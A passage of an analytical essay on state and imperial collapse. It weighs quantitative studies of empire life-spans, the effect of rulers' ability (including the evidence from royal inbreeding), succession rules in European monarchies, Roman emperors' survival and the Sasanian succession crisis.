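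Roman and colleagues put the British Empire's peak in 1923, with *r* at 1.3 per cent and α at 7 per cent a year. On those figures, the empire was growing by 1.3 per cent a year in 1873 and 0.7 per cent in 1913, but shrinking by 4 per cent a year in 1943 and about 21 per cent in 1963. The result generalises a curve named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who described in 1825 how human death rates rise exponentially with age. Roman and colleagues present it as a mathematical version of Tainter's theory that the burdens of complexity eventually outweigh its benefits.

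They fitted the curve to fourteen empires: four European overseas empires, six land empires such as the Mongol and the Mughal, and four wartime conquerors (Nazi Germany, Italy, imperial Japan and Napoleonic France). The typical error was between 3 and 11 per cent of peak territory, a close fit for an equation with so few parameters.

The close fit partly reflects the choice of cases. All fourteen empires rose and fell, and ten come from a set whose growth Marchetti and Ausubel had already fitted to a simpler curve in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*. Roman and colleagues also set conditions that exclude many other empires. The conditions exclude Rome partly because it treated expansion as costly from the start and then held its territory for a long time. They exclude the Byzantine and Ottoman empires because both reorganised themselves repeatedly and faced strong rivals. Limiting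 a model to certain cases is reasonable, but a model that leaves out empires with long plateaus or several recoveries can't show that empires in general must peak and decline.

In the data, the Portuguese Empire lost 90 per cent of its recorded area between 1820 and 1822, and the Mongol Empire fell from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres between 1309 and 1310. Roman and colleagues smoothed out these drops as probable effects of how the source recorded territory. The Mongol drop may be such an effect, but Brazil did declare its independence from Portugal in 1822. The Qing series is also odd, because it continues after the dynasty fell in 1912 and ends with the Republic of China on Taiwan.

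Roman and colleagues looked for burdens that grew at about the fitted rate, to show that the chronophage was more than a mathematical convenience. For Britain they used the overseas staff of the Colonial Service, which grew 18-fold, from roughly 1,000 around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5.4 per cent a year. The fitted rate of 7 per cent would have produced a 45-fold increase. For the Qing they used state spending, which grew at about 2 per cent a year over long periods, against a fitted rate of 1.6 per cent. This match is closer, but they acknowledge that much of the spending went on suppressing rebellions. That makes it a poor measure of how hard the empire was to administer before the rebellions broke out.

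The fitted rates also differ so much that they can hardly describe a single process. The burden doubles about every 1,300 years in the Islamic caliphate and every 32 days in imperial Japan. Part of the problem is that when α*t* is small, e^(α*t*) is roughly 1 + α*t* and the empire's growth rate is roughly −*r*α*t*, so only the product of *r* and α affects the curve. For the caliphate, halving α and doubling *r* would leave the curve almost unchanged, so the data barely constrain how fast any burden grew.

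Nazi Germany shows most clearly that a good fit does not establish a cause. The curve matches its territory more closely than the Qing's, with a typical error of 7 per cent against 10, yet Germany lost its conquests because Allied armies took them back. Roman and colleagues reply that foreign resistance added to the internal burden of holding territory. It no doubt did, but the chronophage then includes the enemy's military force as well as the empire's own administration. In the equation, the burden grows with time alone, whatever the size of the empire, so a rival whose strength increased by α every year would produce the same curve.

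### Power that conceals weakness

Ciliberti's figures on size suggest a different pattern. He measured an empire by the number of modern countries it covered, which is crude but fairly consistent. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they fell, so no loss of territory warned of their fall. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first, during about the last fifth of their lives.

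Lawson and Oak (2014) offer an explanation in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*. In their model, a state consists of factions that decide each round whether to cooperate or rebel. Cooperating factions pool what they produce and divide it according to political power. A larger share brings more power in the next round, so inequality grows as long as peace lasts. A faction that rebels loses part of what it produces as a penalty but keeps the rest, and its political standing improves.

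A simplified example shows how this can end suddenly. Ten factions each produce 10 units. The leader holds 28 per cent of the power and the other nine hold 8 per cent each. A weak faction receives 8 units if it stays and would keep only 7.5 if it rebelled, so all nine stay. Suppose one rebels anyway over a local grievance. It takes away 10 units of product but only 8 per cent of the power, so the other weak factions now receive 7.8 units each. A second rebellion cuts this to 7.6 and a third to 7.4, which is less than a faction could keep by itself, so the remaining six leave at once. If the leader had held 19 per cent of the power and the others 9 per cent each, the rest would not have left until seven had rebelled.

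The state is therefore easiest to break when its leader is richest and looks most secure. In the hazard equation, the local grievance is a shock that might come at any time, and inequality determines whether it is fatal. When Lawson and Oak added moderate amounts of chance and bias to the factions' decisions, sudden collapses still occurred, but the life of each state became much less regular.

They did not test the model against data and chose their historical examples to illustrate it. They also left out poor rulers and missing heirs, which matter in some of those examples. Alexander the Great's empire broke up at the height of its power, as the model would suggest, but he had died without an heir who could hold it together.

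### The same life-spans from different causes

The life-spans of states vary far too widely for states to have a natural term, as Ibn Khaldun thought dynasties had. Life-spans can therefore count against some theories, but it is much harder to infer a cause of collapse from them, as a simulation in Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) shows. The simulation covers Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Every farming state in it has the same internal cause of collapse. Its warrior elite multiplies until it has nearly filled the available places in some region, and civil war follows. A state left alone on a large plain would break up after about 500 years, and its successors, which start with more people, after about 200. Yet only 30 per cent of the simulated states end this way. Neighbours annex the rest first, so life-spans vary widely,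 and a historian who had only the dates could easily miss the internal cause that the states share.

A hazard that rises with age is just as ambiguous, because old states may recover less well from the same shocks or may suffer more shocks because their neighbours have had time to learn and grow. Tim Kohler, another author of the 2023 study, favours internal weakness as the explanation. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, he describes droughts and catastrophes as triggers that may or may not cause collapse, depending on a society's internal dynamics.

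Evidence about how societies recover from shocks bears on the question of fragility more directly than life-spans do. The BBC article describes research on the first farmers of Europe and on the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Both populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as drought shortly before a collapse. Neither group was an empire, and a list of imperial collapses can't show whether empires followed the same pattern, because it leaves out the droughts, invasions and coups they survived. Hoyer and colleagues' collection of past crises is more useful because it includes some that societies survived.

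## How much does the ability of the ruler matter?

A list of the dates when states began and ended leaves out who ruled them. Thomas Carlyle thought this mattered most, and wrote in 1841 that the history of the world was "but the biography of great men". Friedrich Engels believed that without Napoleon, someone else would have filled his place. In terms of the counterfactual test, Engels was claiming that a substitute would have come to much the same end.

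The fact that many able rulers governed flourishing states is weak evidence that ability matters, because success makes rulers look able and helps them stay in power. *Economic growth and political survival*, a study of 160 countries between 1963 and 2001, finds that faster growth makes leaders more likely to keep their positions in both autocracies and democracies. A historian who knows that a reign ended in success may also mistake lucky decisions for wise ones. To separate the effect of a ruler's ability from that of circumstances, a researcher would have to assign rulers of known ability to states at random and compare the results.

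### Inbreeding as a natural experiment

Europe's royal families provide something like a natural experiment on how much a ruler's ability matters. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 reigns in thirteen states, from Portugal and Scotland to Russia and Turkey, between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Its main ratings come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who graded Europe's monarchs in the early twentieth century. Woods read reference works and national histories and gave each ruler a plus for high intellectual ability, a minus for incapacity, or a plus-minus if neither was clear. He rated 123 as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as in between. He also graded how each state fared during the reign, considering its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, public order, territory and prestige.

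The two sets of grades are closely correlated. A monarch one standard deviation abler than average, a little less than one step on Woods's scale, typically had a state that performed 0.62 standard deviations better. But Woods gave both grades, so his opinion of the state may have influenced his opinion of the ruler. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore needed something that affected a ruler's ability but could not have been affected by how the reign went, and they chose inbreeding.

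The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins, 12.5 for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for the child of siblings. A high coefficient makes a person more likely to have two copies of a harmful gene, which can impair mind and body. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was the son of an uncle and niece, but his family had intermarried for so long that his coefficient was 25.4. He did not speak until he was four or walk until he was eight. Carlos III, who belonged to a different dynasty and came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9, and Woods thought him efficient and just.

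Differences in inbreeding between rulers were close to random for this purpose. The throne usually went to the next in line, whether or not he was fit to rule, and his ancestors' marriages had determined how inbred he was. Nobody understood the harm until the twentieth century, so families did not consider it when they arranged marriages. But a dynasty in trouble might still have arranged marriages between cousins for political reasons, leaving an inbred heir with a state that was already in trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated their tests using only inbreeding from marriages before the parents' own, and the results held.

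Among the 238 monarchs with usable genealogies, one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered ability by 0.314 standard deviations and state performance by 0.253. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, the effect of ability is the second figure divided by the first, or about 0.8. The same method gives the effects on territory and on the number of people living in the state's towns:

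| Outcome over a reign | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| State performance, as graded by Woods | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Territory | −5% | +16% |
| Urban population | −4% | +14% |

Inbreeding could also have harmed a state without lowering its ruler's mental ability. Carlos II died childless, and European powers went to war over his succession, which would have happened even if he had been clever. Across the whole sample, however, Ottinger and Voigtländer found no sign that short lives or a lack of children caused the damage. They estimate that lower mental ability caused about three-quarters of it, though they measured each trait too crudely for that share to be exact.

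Able monarchs kept better order and sounder finances. They fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. They increased their urban populations mainly by acquiring towns, and the towns they already had grew no faster than under other rulers.

### How far to trust the grades

Woods relied on authors who already knew how each reign had turned out and were likely to think a king intelligent if his armies won. Ottinger and Voigtländer regraded the monarchs and got similar results, but they also had to use histories written with hindsight. One of Woods's prejudices strengthens their case, because he believed that intermarriage among successful dynasties produced superior rulers and so had no reason to mark inbred kings down.

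The link between inbreeding and territory is the best evidence because it comes from genealogies and maps and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the king. Ottinger and Voigtländer rely on such opinions only when they convert lost territory into an effect of ability. Most of the harm came from the most inbred three-tenths of monarchs, so the evidence is fairly good on how much an incapable king harmed his state, but much weaker on how much a brilliant one helped. It shows nothing about a ruler abler than any in the sample.

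Long projections from these figures are doubtful. Ottinger and Voigtländer calculate that if Spain's rulers had been only as inbred as Prussia's between 1500 and 1790, Spain would have gained 58 per cent in European territory instead of losing 7 per cent. They compound a gain of 3.9 per cent per reign over twelve reigns, but France and Spain's other neighbours would surely have tried to stop such an expansion long before the twelfth reign.

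### Kings under parliaments

The ruler's ability mattered much less where other institutions could stop him. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored how far parliaments and other bodies limited each monarch, using the years shortly before the reign so that the monarch's own conduct could not affect the score. Where the limits were weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability enlarged the state's territory by about 14 per cent and its urban population by 16 per cent. Ability had no detectable effect on either where the limits were substantial.

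In England before 1600, the monarch's ability was about as closely tied to the state's performance as in France or Spain. In the following century, civil war and the revolution of 1688 strengthened parliament, and the connection disappeared. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that parliaments may have protected northern Europe from its increasingly inbred kings.

The evidence that constraints reduce the effect of a ruler's ability is weaker than the main result. The estimate is unreliable because inbreeding is a poor predictor of the combination of ability and constraint. In the simple correlations, constraints reduce the effect of ability on territory but not on urban population. But a direct comparison of inbreeding with both outcomes shows that it did less harm under constrained monarchs, and a separate test based on how often parliaments met also supports this.

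### Leaders who died in office

Modern leaders rarely inherit their posts, but some die unexpectedly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, identified 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000 and whose countries had adequate economic records. They left out assassinations because a failing economy might provoke one. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, omitting the year of the death.

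Growth changes from one five-year period to the next in any case, so they asked whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. In their model:

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, *T* is the number of years in each period, ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other in quality, and θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader one standard deviation better. If leaders made no difference, θ would be zero and only the first term would remain. With σ at 6 percentage points and *T* at 5, that term is 14.4. The actual variance was 31 per cent higher, an excess of about 4.5. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, 2θ² equals 4.5, so θ is 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

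"Quality" here means anything about a leader that alters growth, including aims and ideology as well as intelligence. Under Samora Machel, who nationalised land in Mozambique and faced a guerrilla insurgency, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year. After he died in 1986, his successor turned towards free markets and sought peace, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent. In Taiwan, by contrast, growth did not visibly change when Chiang Kai-shek's son took over in 1975. With this method, we can't distinguish a leader who made no difference from one whose successor was just like him.

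When Jones and Olken looked at autocrats alone, θ rose to 2.1 points. They found no detectable effect among democratic leaders, and the strongest effects among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. This fits the evidence from Europe's parliaments, but they tested autocrats and democratic leaders separately, and detecting an effect in only one group doesn't show that the effect differs between them. Democracies may also replace a dead leader with someone similar, often from the same party.

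Jones and Olken became more cautious about whether countries do better once an autocrat has gone. In an early draft of *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2003) reported that growth rose by 3 percentage points after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders. In the next draft, Jones and Olken (2004) still found gains of up to 3 points but warned that the size of the gains depended on how they weighted the cases. By 2005, the average change was a rise of 0.4 points after the death of an autocrat and a fall of 0.5 after that of a democrat, and the difference was not statistically significant. Over these revisions, the evidence that autocrats affect growth weakened much less than the evidence that their deaths improve it.

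Good and bad leaders partly cancel each other out over a long period. If an empire has five reigns of equal length in a century and each ruler's quality is independent of the last, the typical effect on average growth over the century is 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points a year. That is still large compared with the one-point gap in growth that lets a rival half an empire's size catch up in 71 years. The premodern effect was probably much smaller. In six European states with yearly estimates of output, Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch one standard deviation more able added only about 0.2 points a year to growth, which would average out to less than 0.1 over five reigns.

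### Why it is hard to know who was good

Leaders can matter a good deal without anyone being able to tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950. They borrowed a method for judging schoolteachers by their pupils' test results, which gives a leader only part of the credit for good years because some of them were luck. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, the share of unusual growth to credit to the leader is:

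share = *q*²/(*q*² + σ²/*T*)

This time *T* is the leader's years in office, and *q* is how much leaders typically differ in their effect on growth. If *q* is 1.5 points, σ is 5 and the leader has been in office for six years, the share credited to the leader is 2.25/(2.25 + 4.17), or 35 per cent. A leader whose country grew 3 points faster than usual over those six years would therefore get credit for about 1 point. After twenty years the share would be 64 per cent.

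Easterly and Pennings found effects distinguishable from zero for only 44 of 646 leaders. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming all leaders were equally good. Their best performer was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. Deng Xiaoping did not make the list, partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because it was also high under other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower was among the worst, partly because they compared the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time.

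These results are consistent with those of Jones and Olken, since Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders typically differ by 1.3 percentage points of growth, close to the earlier figure of 1.5. But the new results weaken the contrast between political systems. Leaders differed by 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap that chance could explain. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a clear effect, because growth in their countries was nearly twice as volatile, which made their effects harder to detect.

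*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) used data on 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. It found more autocrats with unusually slow economic growth than chance would predict, but no more with unusually fast growth. The successful autocrats had mostly taken over economies that were already growing well. Growth did not speed up when they took power, but it fell when the unsuccessful autocrats took power.

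The fall in growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rizio and Skali selected these leaders for their poor growth in office, which made growth likely to look worse after they took power. Selecting the successful autocrats for high growth should likewise have made growth appear to rise under them, but no rise appeared. The results therefore cast doubt on the benefits of a good autocrat, but are less useful for measuring the damage done by a bad one.

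### What unchecked power is worth

A ruler whom nobody can stop is free to push through a wise reform or start a ruinous war. According to Jones and Olken's figures, an autocrat one standard deviation better or worse than average raises or lowers annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted by Easterly and Pennings, calls autocracy a "risky gamble". But leaders may not be the only reason autocracies have a wider range of results. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) notes that autocratic systems may vary more in quality, or that democracies may cope better with external shocks.

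Even if good and bad rulers balance out in their effect on growth, they may not balance out in their effect on an empire's survival. An able ruler can't reduce the risk of collapse below zero, but an incapable one can raise it many times over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent under an able ruler, 0.5 per cent under an ordinary one and 2 per cent under an incapable one. If all three kinds are equally common, the average risk is 0.9 per cent, nearly twice the risk under ordinary rulers alone. Such an empire would be safer if it limited what its rulers could do, though it would lose some of the benefit of able ones.

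An incapable king is a contingent cause of decline, because a different child might have inherited, but a hereditary monarchy's exposure to incapable kings is structural. Woods judged 128 of the 339 monarchs he studied incapable. If each reign were an independent draw with those odds, a dynasty would have only a 9 per cent chance of getting through five reigns without an incapable monarch. The odds were worse in dynasties that kept marrying their relatives, because inbreeding built up over the generations.

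## What happens to a state when its ruler dies?

Hereditary monarchy gave Spain Carlos II, but it also let everyone know who would reign next. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people had accepted the risk of children and imbeciles on the throne to avoid disputes over the choice of good kings. A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes called the right of succession an "artificial eternity of life", since without it a monarch's subjects would return to war as soon as he died.

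A ruler's death is most dangerous to a state when that ruler holds the government together. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, the political scientists Kokkonen and Sundell compare such a ruler to the keystone of an arch. Where courts, a legislature and permanent agencies share power, the others keep working while one changes leadership. An outsider can also take advantage of a disputed succession. When Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1531, two brothers were already fighting for its throne.

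### Nervous courtiers and impatient heirs

A ruler needs generals, ministers and great landowners to govern a large state, and he keeps them loyal with offices, land and money. Once he is old or ill, they can no longer rely on his promises. If nobody knows who will succeed him, his supporters have to prepare for a struggle in which the losers may go to prison or die, and some may strike first. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) calls this the coordination problem.

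Naming an heir solves the problem of succession, because the ruler's supporters can gather round that person. But it also gives the heir a strong reason to want the ruler dead and a growing following at court. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown prince problem in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock later argued that a much younger heir is less dangerous.

Suppose a ruler is 50 and everyone in his family lives to 65. A son of 25 who waits his turn will reign for 25 years. If he seizes the throne now, he will reign for 40, but if he fails, he will die. On average, he gains by rebelling only if his chance of success is above 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. The ruler's brother, who is 47, would reign for 3 years if he waited and 18 if he rebelled, so he gains by rebelling if his chance of success is above one in six.

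Elizabeth I of England avoided naming a successor because, she told the Scottish ambassador, the English had "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". Jørgen Møller, who recounts this in OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), thinks most modern dictators also avoid naming one, which is one reason many dictatorships end with their first leader. The threat to rulers usually comes from people close to them. Kokkonen and Sundell quote figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik showing that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those removals.

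### Ways of choosing the next ruler

A succession rule has to deal with both problems and still produce someone who can govern and lead an army. Many Roman emperors came to power by acclamation, meaning their soldiers hailed them as emperor. This method favours men whom troops will follow, but it makes every popular general a possible rival, even while the emperor is healthy.

Medieval elections were more orderly. A small elite voted and usually chose from a single royal family. The electors could pick an experienced adult, and the reigning king had no crown prince to fear. But nobody knew the result in advance, and the throne stood empty until the electors agreed.

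In early Poland and Kievan Rus, the throne passed from brother to brother before going to the next generation, a rule known as agnatic seniority. The rule made clear who the heir was, and he was usually a grown man, but he was also close to the ruler's own age. New Ottoman sultans once killed their brothers, but the dynasty later adopted a form of seniority too.

Primogeniture gives the whole realm to the eldest son. Everyone knows who he is, and he is young enough to wait for the throne. But nobody chooses him for his ability, and he may inherit as a child. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine. Henry's regent had to fight a civil war while the French crown prince tried to take the throne.

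Some rulers could choose anyone they liked as successor, as Peter the Great's law allowed in Russia. They often put off the decision or changed their minds. Doubt over whom Edward the Confessor had chosen helped bring about the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

### Deposition in Europe, 1000–1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

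| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority among brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap between ruler and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

Primogeniture spread during centuries when the murder of kings was becoming rarer anyway, so these averages may exaggerate its effect. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore controlled for the date, along with religion, parliaments, foreign threats and the age of the state, when they estimated a king's risk of being deposed at each point in his reign. They counted a king who died peacefully as not deposed up to his death. The estimated risk was 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election.

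Perhaps, though, only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. Comparing different periods in the history of the same state helps guard against this possibility. Compared with election, the hazard was 66 per cent lower under primogeniture and about 2.6 times as high under seniority. Parliaments, which seemed to halve the hazard in comparisons between states, had no detectable effect within the same state. This is the most persuasive test, although it relies on the 12 states that changed their succession rule.

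Two of their choices favour primogeniture. They counted a new succession law only if a ruler then succeeded under it and avoided deposition for a year. This excluded laws that failed immediately, so newly adopted rules look safer than they were. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons. Impatient brothers may explain some of this, but people who overthrow a king also have good reason not to crown his son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that it may be hard to separate cause from effect here.

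Kokkonen and Sundell suggest, more tentatively, that primogeniture helped states to survive. Of 19 states that used it throughout, 10 were still independent in 1800, and a foreign power had conquered only one of the others. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority had lost their independence. The count depends heavily on the Holy Roman Empire, an elective monarchy that existed in name until 1806. Kokkonen and Sundell treat it as ending in 1356 and count its leading principalities as separate states from then on. This puts a very long-lived elective monarchy among the failures and six of its principalities among the ten successes. Lyon (2023), in *Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, criticises a later book for making the same choice.

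Primogeniture was also a military disadvantage at first. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs in states that used it than in other states, perhaps because inexperienced kings fought badly. It was reasonable for a noble in 1050 to want a proven soldier on the throne. This pattern reversed only after two or three hundred years.

### From a death to a civil war

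A palace coup can remove a king and leave the state intact, so deposition is an imperfect guide to how much a succession endangers the state. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell studied civil war itself in *The Politics of Succession* (2022), which covers more than 700 rulers in 27 European monarchies over the same eight centuries. They found that civil war was more likely when the throne changed hands, but less so in states with primogeniture.

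Wars also kill kings, so some of that connection could run the other way. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) summarises an earlier study by Kokkonen and Sundell that dealt with this by using natural deaths in 28 states, much as Jones and Olken did for modern leaders. These deaths still substantially raised the risk of civil war, and wars of succession became much rarer when hereditary monarchy replaced elective monarchy. This is good evidence that succession itself was dangerous. The study probably understates the danger, because nobles who expected an old king to die soon could start fighting while he was still alive.

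### The Roman emperors

The Roman Empire never had a settled law of succession. Sons, adopted heirs, generals and the Senate's candidates all took the throne, and a claim usually lasted as long as the army supported it. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied how long emperors survived in the way engineers study the reliability of machines (Georgia Tech, 2020). Of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, 62 per cent died violently, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How long does a Roman emperor last for?* (2023).

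Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, fitted another curve to the same emperors. For the first 13 years of a reign, apart from the opening months, it is roughly:

share not yet killed after *t* years = 0.25 + 0.75 × (2*t*)^(−0.38)

The 0.25 is the share of emperors who would never have died violently, however long they reigned. The other 75 per cent is higher than the 62 per cent Saleh counted because some emperors who would have been killed died naturally first. On this curve, about one emperor in six had died violently within a year, and 44 per cent within five. The yearly risk fell from about 27 per cent at the end of the first year to less than 2 per cent after twelve years.

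The risk rises sharply again 13 years into a reign. Francisco Rodrigues, one of the team, suggested to Agência FAPESP that by then rivals may have given up hope of inheriting naturally, which would be a delayed form of the crown prince problem. Old enemies might also have regrouped. But most emperors had died by this point, so a few murders could account for the jump. Saleh's curve is different, with the risk rising from about year 11. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, their best model needed several such turning points. The high risk at the start of a reign is much better established than the later rise.

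Emperors who inherited by birth lasted significantly longer than those who came to power in other ways. This fits the European evidence, though a son was also more likely to inherit peacefully if his father had left the empire in good order.

### Persia after Khosrow II

The Sasanian dynasty ruled Persia from 224 to 651 with no fixed rule for which member of the family should reign. In 602 Khosrow II went to war with the Byzantine Empire, and in 614 his armies took Jerusalem. The Byzantine emperor Heraclius destroyed a Persian army at Nineveh in December 627. Within about two months, Persian nobles had overthrown Khosrow, and his son Kavad II had him executed.

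Kavad then killed his brothers and any other likely claimants he could find. He died within months, probably of the plague spreading through the empire, and his heir, Ardashir III, was about seven. In April 630 the general Shahrbaraz seized the throne, and nobles killed him forty days later.

Kavad had left so few princes alive that the nobles turned to Khosrow's daughters, first Boran and then Azarmidokht. Farrukh Hormizd, a powerful commander, proposed to Azarmidokht. *Sasanian civil war of 628–632* recounts that when she refused, he declared himself leader of the people and minted coins as a king would. She had him killed, and his son Rostam overthrew her in revenge. Boran returned to the throne, but Piruz Khosrow, who led a rival faction, apparently had her suffocated.

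Rostam and Piruz went back to fighting until their own men, alarmed by the state of the country, threatened them both. In 632 they agreed to crown Khosrow's grandson Yazdegerd III, who had spent the civil war in hiding. He was about eight, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Yazdegerd III*. Holmes's *Fall of the Sassanid Empire* (2022) counts ten claimants who rose and fell in those four years. Arab armies began invading in 633, and Yazdegerd spent much of his reign fleeing from province to province until an assassin killed him at Marw in 651.

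Explanations of the Arab conquest of Iran often reflect feelings about Islam. Mizan Project's *The Arab Conquests and Sasanian Iran* describes one camp that credits the power of Islam's ideas and another, nostalgic for the old empire, that looks for a fault in the Sasanian system. Defeat set off the civil war over the succession, since Khosrow had reigned for 37 years and fell only after losing at Nineveh. World History Encyclopedia's *Khosrow II* also attributes the civil war to his long struggle with the Byzantines.

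Defeat explains much less of what happened after 628, because losing a war doesn't kill a royal family's princes. Kavad killed them because any of them could have claimed his throne, and when he died no adult uncle was left to govern for his son. He would have had less reason to kill them under a rule that recognised only one heir. His own early death was a matter of chance, and if he had lived another twenty years, the massacre might look like a brutal but successful way of securing his reign.

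The same war had exhausted the Byzantines, and the same Arab armies attacked them, but they survived despite losing Syria and Egypt. They met the first invasions under an established emperor, Heraclius, who reigned until 641. But they had also won the war, and their capital had huge walls and was far from Arabia, while the Persian capital, Ctesiphon, stood on the exposed Mesopotamian plain. Even a united Persia would probably have lost Mesopotamia, but it might have kept the Iranian plateau, where mountains gave a defender more chance to recover.

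By the time of the main invasion, the succession war was over and Persia could still raise large armies. Rostam commanded the one that the Arabs defeated at al-Qadisiyya in about 636. The war's lasting damage was to the government, which now had a child king and depended on nobles who had just spent four years fighting one another. Defeat and exhaustion had brought on the war, and the lack of a settled rule for succession made it longer and more destructive.

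### How rules change the odds

In the hazard equation, a succession rule can reduce the risk of war by making changes of ruler rarer or by making each one less likely to start a war. By Kokkonen and Sundell's averages, a new monarch arrived every 21.6 years under primogeniture and every 12.4 under election. If, to use invented odds, one succession in ten led to civil war under primogeniture and one in five under election, primogeniture would bring a succession war every 216 years on average, and election one every 62. In proportional terms, longer reigns would account for nearly half of the difference and safer successions for the rest.

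Changing rulers often can raise a state's overall risk of civil war even if each succession is relatively safe. In *The Changing of the Guard*, Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues studied a thousand years of European history and two centuries of world history. They found that some fairly democratic systems had a higher overall probability of succession-related civil war than some autocracies, mainly because they changed leaders more often. Successions have become far more common over the past 200 years, but the total amount of succession-related violence has risen only slightly, so the average succession must have become less violent.

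Having a known heir from the next generation seems to matter more for stability than whether he is the eldest son. Lyon points out that China was among the most stable states in history without practising primogeniture. Ethnic Han emperors could choose which son would succeed them, but that one son inherited everything. Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, therefore groups such dynasties with those that used primogeniture. Across more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia, rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where one son inherited the whole realm and about 6 where other rules applied.

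States could not simply adopt the safest succession rule. Smith argues that the cavalry armies of Inner Asia, the steppe and dry country east of the Black Sea, needed a proven adult commander because mounted warriors could easily desert a weak ruler for a stronger one. He graded each dynasty's reliance on such cavalry as none, partial or full, and each step up made father-to-son succession about 30 percentage points less likely. Conquerors from the steppe also brought their customs with them. In northern India, average reigns began to shorten around 1150, during a period of conquest by Turkic and Afghan armies. The Bahmani Sultanate of central India later lost its steady supply of steppe horsemen and came to rely on local troops. After fighting within the dynasty, its rulers established the custom that the eldest son inherits.

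## Do old rulers and long reigns bring stagnation?

Longer reigns mean fewer dangerous successions but also older rulers, whom historians often blame for lack of direction, corruption and unfinished wars. An old ruler usually has an ageing body, has held power for many years and has few years left to rule. Each of these can harm a state in a different way, and each can occur without the others.

### Age, tenure and horizon

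Biological ageing weakens the ruler himself. He tires sooner, forgets more and may be ill for months, so decisions are delayed or made by whoever controls access to him.

A long tenure in power can do harm even if the ruler stays healthy. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) draws on what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. People hide bad news from a ruler who can ruin them, and he knows it, so he can't trust what they tell him. Over the years he gets rid of the independent colleagues he started with and relies on relatives and flatterers, so his information gets worse. He is also responsible for the policies that most need changing, so he would have to blame himself for a failed war that a successor could blame on him. *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman, 2012) presents evidence that leaders grow more conservative with time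 in office, and that rising incomes usually lead to more democratic government only after the incumbent has gone.

A ruler's horizon is the time he expects to remain in power. The economist Mancur Olson compared a secure autocrat to a "stationary bandit", who leaves his subjects enough to prosper because he will tax them again next year, whereas a "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on. Suppose a road costs 100 units and brings in 10 a year in extra tax. A ruler who expects another 25 years in power gains by building it, but one who expects five does not, unless he cares what his heirs inherit. When a ruler's horizon is short, his ministers also start to court possible successors and put off decisions that the next ruler might punish.

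Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya at 27, so after twenty years in power he was only 47. Venice had the opposite arrangement, with doges who held office for life but started late. *Alternation through Death* reports that they took office at an average age of 68, compared with 33 for European kings of the period. Venice had few coups in several centuries, but councils tightly limited the doge's power, so its record doesn't prove that old rulers are harmless. A young king with a fatal illness has a short horizon even if he hasn't ruled for long.

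A ruler's age and time in power increase together, so to separate the effects of the two, researchers have to compare rulers who came to power at different ages.

### Dictators are getting older

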